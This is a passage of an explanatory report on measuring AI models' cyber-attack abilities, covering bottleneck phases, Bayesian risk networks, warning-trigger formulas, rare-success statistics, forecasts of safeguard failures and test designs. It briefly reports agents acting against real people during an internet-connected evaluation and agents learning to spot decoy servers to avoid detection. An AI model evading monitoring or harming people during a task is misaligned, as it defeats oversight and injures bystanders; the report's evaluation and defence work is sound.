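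| Gathering information | 11% | 9-fold |
| Exploiting flaws | 6% | 16-fold |

In early 2025, exploiting flaws was the bottleneck by this measure. The pattern was reversed when Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model scored 100 percent on short tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws, but 52 percent on avoiding detection. The tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the bottleneck seems to have moved within 18 months. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the second step regularly. Rodriguez and colleagues had already warned that most evaluations neglect how attackers hide and keep their access.

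A wrong guess about the bottleneck can make an accurate test useless. As an example, Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite studies of how convincing AI-written phishing messages are. The researcher Cormac Herley has argued that scammers deliberately write unconvincing messages, so that only the most gullible people reply. If Herley is right, those studies measured a skill that many scammers don't want.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda mainly object that a test score measures only part of a risk. An evaluator also needs to know whether attackers would adopt the tested ability and how much harm they could do with it. They gave three leading chatbots of the time 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask. The chatbots refused at most a tenth of the questions, and the best two answered about half correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as moderate, because the answers mostly helped people who already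 had some skill use known techniques faster.

They also discuss the objection that evaluators should test many abilities and treat the results as an early warning, because nobody can reliably predict which ability will become dangerous. They reply that researchers must set priorities because their time is limited. Evaluators can do some of both by running quick tests of many abilities and saving the time-consuming tests for the current bottleneck.

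### Combining the evidence

One test is rarely enough to show whether a bottleneck is gone. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes combining test results, attack records and expert opinion in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables in which each link specifies how one variable affects the probability of another. New evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others.

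Suppose experts think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model can get a group past the hospital bottleneck. The model then passes a test that 80 percent of models with this ability would pass, and 10 percent of those without it. The probability that it has the ability rises to:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 47 percent

If a week-long shutdown this year has a 20 percent chance when the model has the ability and a 2 percent chance otherwise, the overall chance rises from 3.8 to 10.5 percent. A government that set its trigger at 10 percent would act, even though the model probably lacks the ability.

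Analysts can also vary the inputs to see which ones affect the result most, and set intermediate limits for those. In this example, the result depends heavily on how often models without the ability pass the test. If that rate were 30 percent instead of 10, the chance of a shutdown would be only 6.1 percent and the government would not act. Evaluators rarely know this rate, so experts would have to estimate it.

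The proposal acknowledges this lack of data. It also warns that simple networks treat each phase as either a success or a failure, which leaves out partial success, and that a network goes out of date unless someone keeps updating it. A network also cannot determine how much risk society should accept.

### How far ahead to set the trigger

If the measured quantity doubles every D months and the response takes R months, then:

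trigger level = threshold / 2^(R/D)

With AISI's February doubling time of 4.7 months and a response that takes six months, the trigger belongs at 41 percent of the threshold. For a 40-hour time-horizon threshold, that is 16.5 hours.

A new model can also be well ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview was by about seven months. Allowing for another such jump adds seven months to R, which lowers the trigger to 15 percent of the threshold, or 5.9 hours. These figures only illustrate the method, because they combine a doubling time from AISI's hacking puzzles with a lead measured on a different scale, Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks.

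| Doubling time | Six-month response | Six-month response and a seven-month jump | Two-year response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 59% | 32% | 13% |
| 4.7 months | 41% | 15% | 3% |
| 3 months | 25% | 5% | 0.4% |

For a hospital that needs ten years to replace its scanners, the formula gives a trigger at a time horizon of 0.003 seconds. No trigger can help with a response that slow, so the hospital needs protection that doesn't depend on a warning, such as keeping the scanners off its main network.

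R must include every delay. If a developer tests its models every three months, a model may pass the trigger almost three months before anyone notices. Allowing for that lowers the trigger from 41 to 27 percent. If deciding on the response in advance saves a month of meetings, the trigger can rise from 41 to 48 percent, which means fewer false alarms.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after two models solved Zero Energy. An organisation that waits for such advice before it starts planning has less time to act.

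The formula works for quantities that keep doubling, such as time horizons, but not for success rates, which can't exceed 100 percent. Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, can convert time horizons into success rates. If the threshold is a 50 percent chance of completing an attack and time horizons double every 4.7 months, the success rate would be 19 percent six months before the threshold is reached and 0.9 percent 13 months before. A cautious trigger may therefore require evaluators to detect success at an attack that an AI fails to complete more than 99 times in 100.

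### Successes too rare to appear in ten attempts

Ten attempts would miss a success rate of 0.9 percent about 91 percent of the time. If a model fails in all of n independent attempts, the highest true success rate that evaluators can't rule out at 95 percent confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten attempts, this is 26 percent. It takes 74 failed attempts to rule out a rate of 4 percent, the break-even point in the earlier example, and about 300 to rule out 1 percent. An attacker with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. Zero successes are therefore weak reassurance unless there were many attempts. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero on AISI's Zero Energy network did not indicate that GPT-6 Astra would soon solve it every time.

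Three hundred runs at $168 each would cost about $50,000, which a leading developer can easily afford. Failed runs may cost more than successful ones, because a model can keep trying until its budget runs out.

Evaluators can also start the model partway through an attack. Suppose an attack has four phases, each with a 30 percent chance of success. The whole attack works 0.8 percent of the time, and there is a 44 percent chance that 100 full attempts all fail. If evaluators run each phase 25 times, with the network set up as if the earlier phases had worked, they can expect seven or eight successes per phase and multiply the four success rates to estimate the rate for the whole attack. The estimate will be too high if models make more mistakes late in a long attack.

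Searching for a single success is quicker, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure of a model's safeguards doesn't show how probable such failures are. Similarly, an expert who coaxes a model through an attack once shows that the attack is possible, but not how often an ordinary criminal would succeed.

### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

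*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk of events that never occur in a test, though it covers harmful answers rather than attacks. Even a request that a model nearly always refuses has a small chance of getting a harmful answer. A developer may test 1,000 requests while users send billions, so much of the risk comes from a few unusually effective requests that the test probably missed.

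Jones and colleagues found that the chance of a harmful answer to the most effective requests grows predictably with the number of requests. If Q(n) is the chance that only one request in n reaches or exceeds, then roughly:

log Q(n) = −c / n^k

They estimate the constants c and k from the ten most effective requests in the test. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 requests, and the last two are forecasts. Each time n grows tenfold, the size of the exponent shrinks by a third.

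| n | Q(n) | Approximate chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 10^−4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.78 | 1 in 60 |

The developer would probably see no harmful answer if it sent each of its 1,000 requests once. But someone with 100,000 requests could expect one of them to get a harmful answer about once in 60 tries.

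Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the most effective of 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 72 percent across all the test sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell-shaped curve to all the requests.

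To save computing power, most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) criticises this shortcut and presents a way to estimate the chance of any harmful answer with less computing power. Jones and colleagues also assumed that users send the same kinds of requests as the test contains, but attackers who adapt to the model will send different ones.

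A later test shows how much that assumption matters. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user messages marked as toxic, and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. Such forecasts can fail when a small test lacks a rare but effective kind of request. If one request in 10,000 is of that kind, a test of 1,000 requests has a 90 percent chance of containing none, while 100,000 requests from users would contain about ten.

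Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecasts about 60-fold on average. The improvement on the toxic messages was much smaller.

These studies apply most directly to forecasting how often a model's safeguards will fail. Evaluators might also use the method on attacks, by estimating a model's chance of success against each of 1,000 test networks and extrapolating to the weakest of 100,000 real ones. But real networks will have kinds of weakness that the test networks lack, so the forecast could easily be too low.

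### Comparing test designs

Evaluators can measure a bottleneck in several ways, and each is suited to a different kind of threshold.

| Design | Threshold it can detect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for steps completed | A model is close to finishing a long attack | One hard step can hold up a model that could do the rest |
| Cost per success at several budgets | An attack becomes profitable | The test leaves out costs such as laundering money |
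| Defended networks | Attacks on well-protected organisations become feasible | The result depends on the defence that evaluators choose |
| Trials of people with and without AI | A particular group gains an ability | Newer models overtake the results |
| Field signals, such as decoy servers | Attackers start using an ability | The signal comes late, and attackers may avoid decoys |

Partial credit can reveal progress even when a model has completed no attacks. Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps on The Last Ones was a better warning than its lack of completed runs. But a model that stops at step 16 may lack a hacking skill, or it may have lost track of a long plan. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, results on AISI's networks don't show which explanation is right. The difference matters because a skilled person could do the planning for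 the model. Testing the later steps separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

An attack becomes profitable once the cost per success (the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate) falls below the payoff. Evaluators should measure this cost at several budgets, because AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance kept rising with computing power. Suppose a model succeeds 0.1 percent of the time with $20 per attempt, 2 percent with $200, and 10 percent with $2,000. Each success costs $20,000 at the lowest and highest budgets but $10,000 at the middle one. If the attack pays $15,000, evaluators who tested only the $20 and $2,000 budgets would wrongly conclude that it loses money.

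The software around a model also affects how it performs. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested nine American and nine Chinese models without any supporting software, and only Claude Mythos completed the intrusion. Adding one piece of software overturned the firm's ranking of the models, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) warns that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk".

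Defended networks are the best way to test whether an attacker could go unnoticed, which is the bottleneck in the hospital example. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes test networks in which AI defenders work during the attack. The researchers tried a defender at one point on the attacker's likely route, a defender on every machine, and a defender with control of the whole network. Evaluators could use these setups to set separate thresholds for a small clinic and a large bank.

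The defences used in an evaluation can determine its result. When AISI let AI agents look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems, a basic alert system flagged none of their activity, but more advanced monitoring detected the agents. Evaluators should therefore use defences that match those of the organisations whose security they are worried about.

Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in one evaluation because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring. Such controls make tests safer but less like real attacks.

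*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift study commissioned by AISI that gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. About half had access to AI systems. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical skills, but the differences between the groups were mostly not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

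*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 novices in which AI had no significant effect on how many finished the work. The trial may have been too small to detect an important effect. If 20 percent of novices finish without AI and 38 percent with it, researchers need nearly 100 novices in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Giving partial credit for intermediate steps can make a trial more sensitive, and in this one AI probably helped novices get further through those steps.

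Trials also take so long that their results can be out of date on publication. Aguirre and colleagues published theirs in May 2026. In June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that newer models, working as agents with little human help, had solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. Anyone who had used the first result to set a trigger would have been reassured about abilities that were already widely available.

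Testing an agent alone can't replace these trials, because people may succeed where the agent fails. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a security-testing trial with 40 people in matched pairs, with one person in each pair given an AI agent. On its own, the agent couldn't get a foothold on any internal machine, but that score of zero doesn't show how much it would help a skilled attacker.

Field signals show whether attackers are using an ability outside the laboratory. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) reported on decoy servers designed to recognise AI agents. In about three months, the servers recorded 8.1 million interactions, of which eight looked like possible attacks by AI. With so few cases, even a large increase is hard to detect. The number in the next three months would have to reach 18 to pass the change-point test described earlier.

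Attackers may also learn to recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an AI agent correctly identified decoys 97 percent of the time when its instructions included clues about what to look for, and 19 percent of the time when they did not. A falling count might therefore mean that attackers had become more careful. A decoy also detects an ability only once someone is using it, which is too late for the main trigger. It is more useful for checking whether the trigger was set too high.

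### Why trends are still needed

Developers who test for a threshold still need to know the trend, because the safety margin depends on the doubling time. A developer who knows only that a model has a time horizon of 16.5 hours can't tell whether a model will reach 40 hours in six months or two years.

Evaluators should measure the doubling time of the bottleneck rather than of hacking ability in general. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate on long attack scenarios more than doubled, but the rate for avoiding detection hardly changed. An alarm based on the general trend would go off too early if avoiding detection is the bottleneck, and too late if the bottleneck were improving faster than everything else. Evaluators can get a trend for a new test immediately by running older models on it, as AISI did with seven models released over 18 months.

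The margin also depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Suppose a developer's safeguards keep criminals from using its model for hacking until an open-weight model catches up four months later. Defenders who need a year to prepare could then start when the best closed model is eight months from the threshold rather than twelve. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, their trigger would rise from 17 to 31 percent of the threshold. To wait that long, they would have to be confident that the safeguards work and that the four-month gap will last.

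Developers should also recalculate the margin whenever new models depart from the trend. If the doubling time has fallen from 4.7 months to three, a trigger at 41 percent of the threshold gives 3.8 months of warning instead of six.
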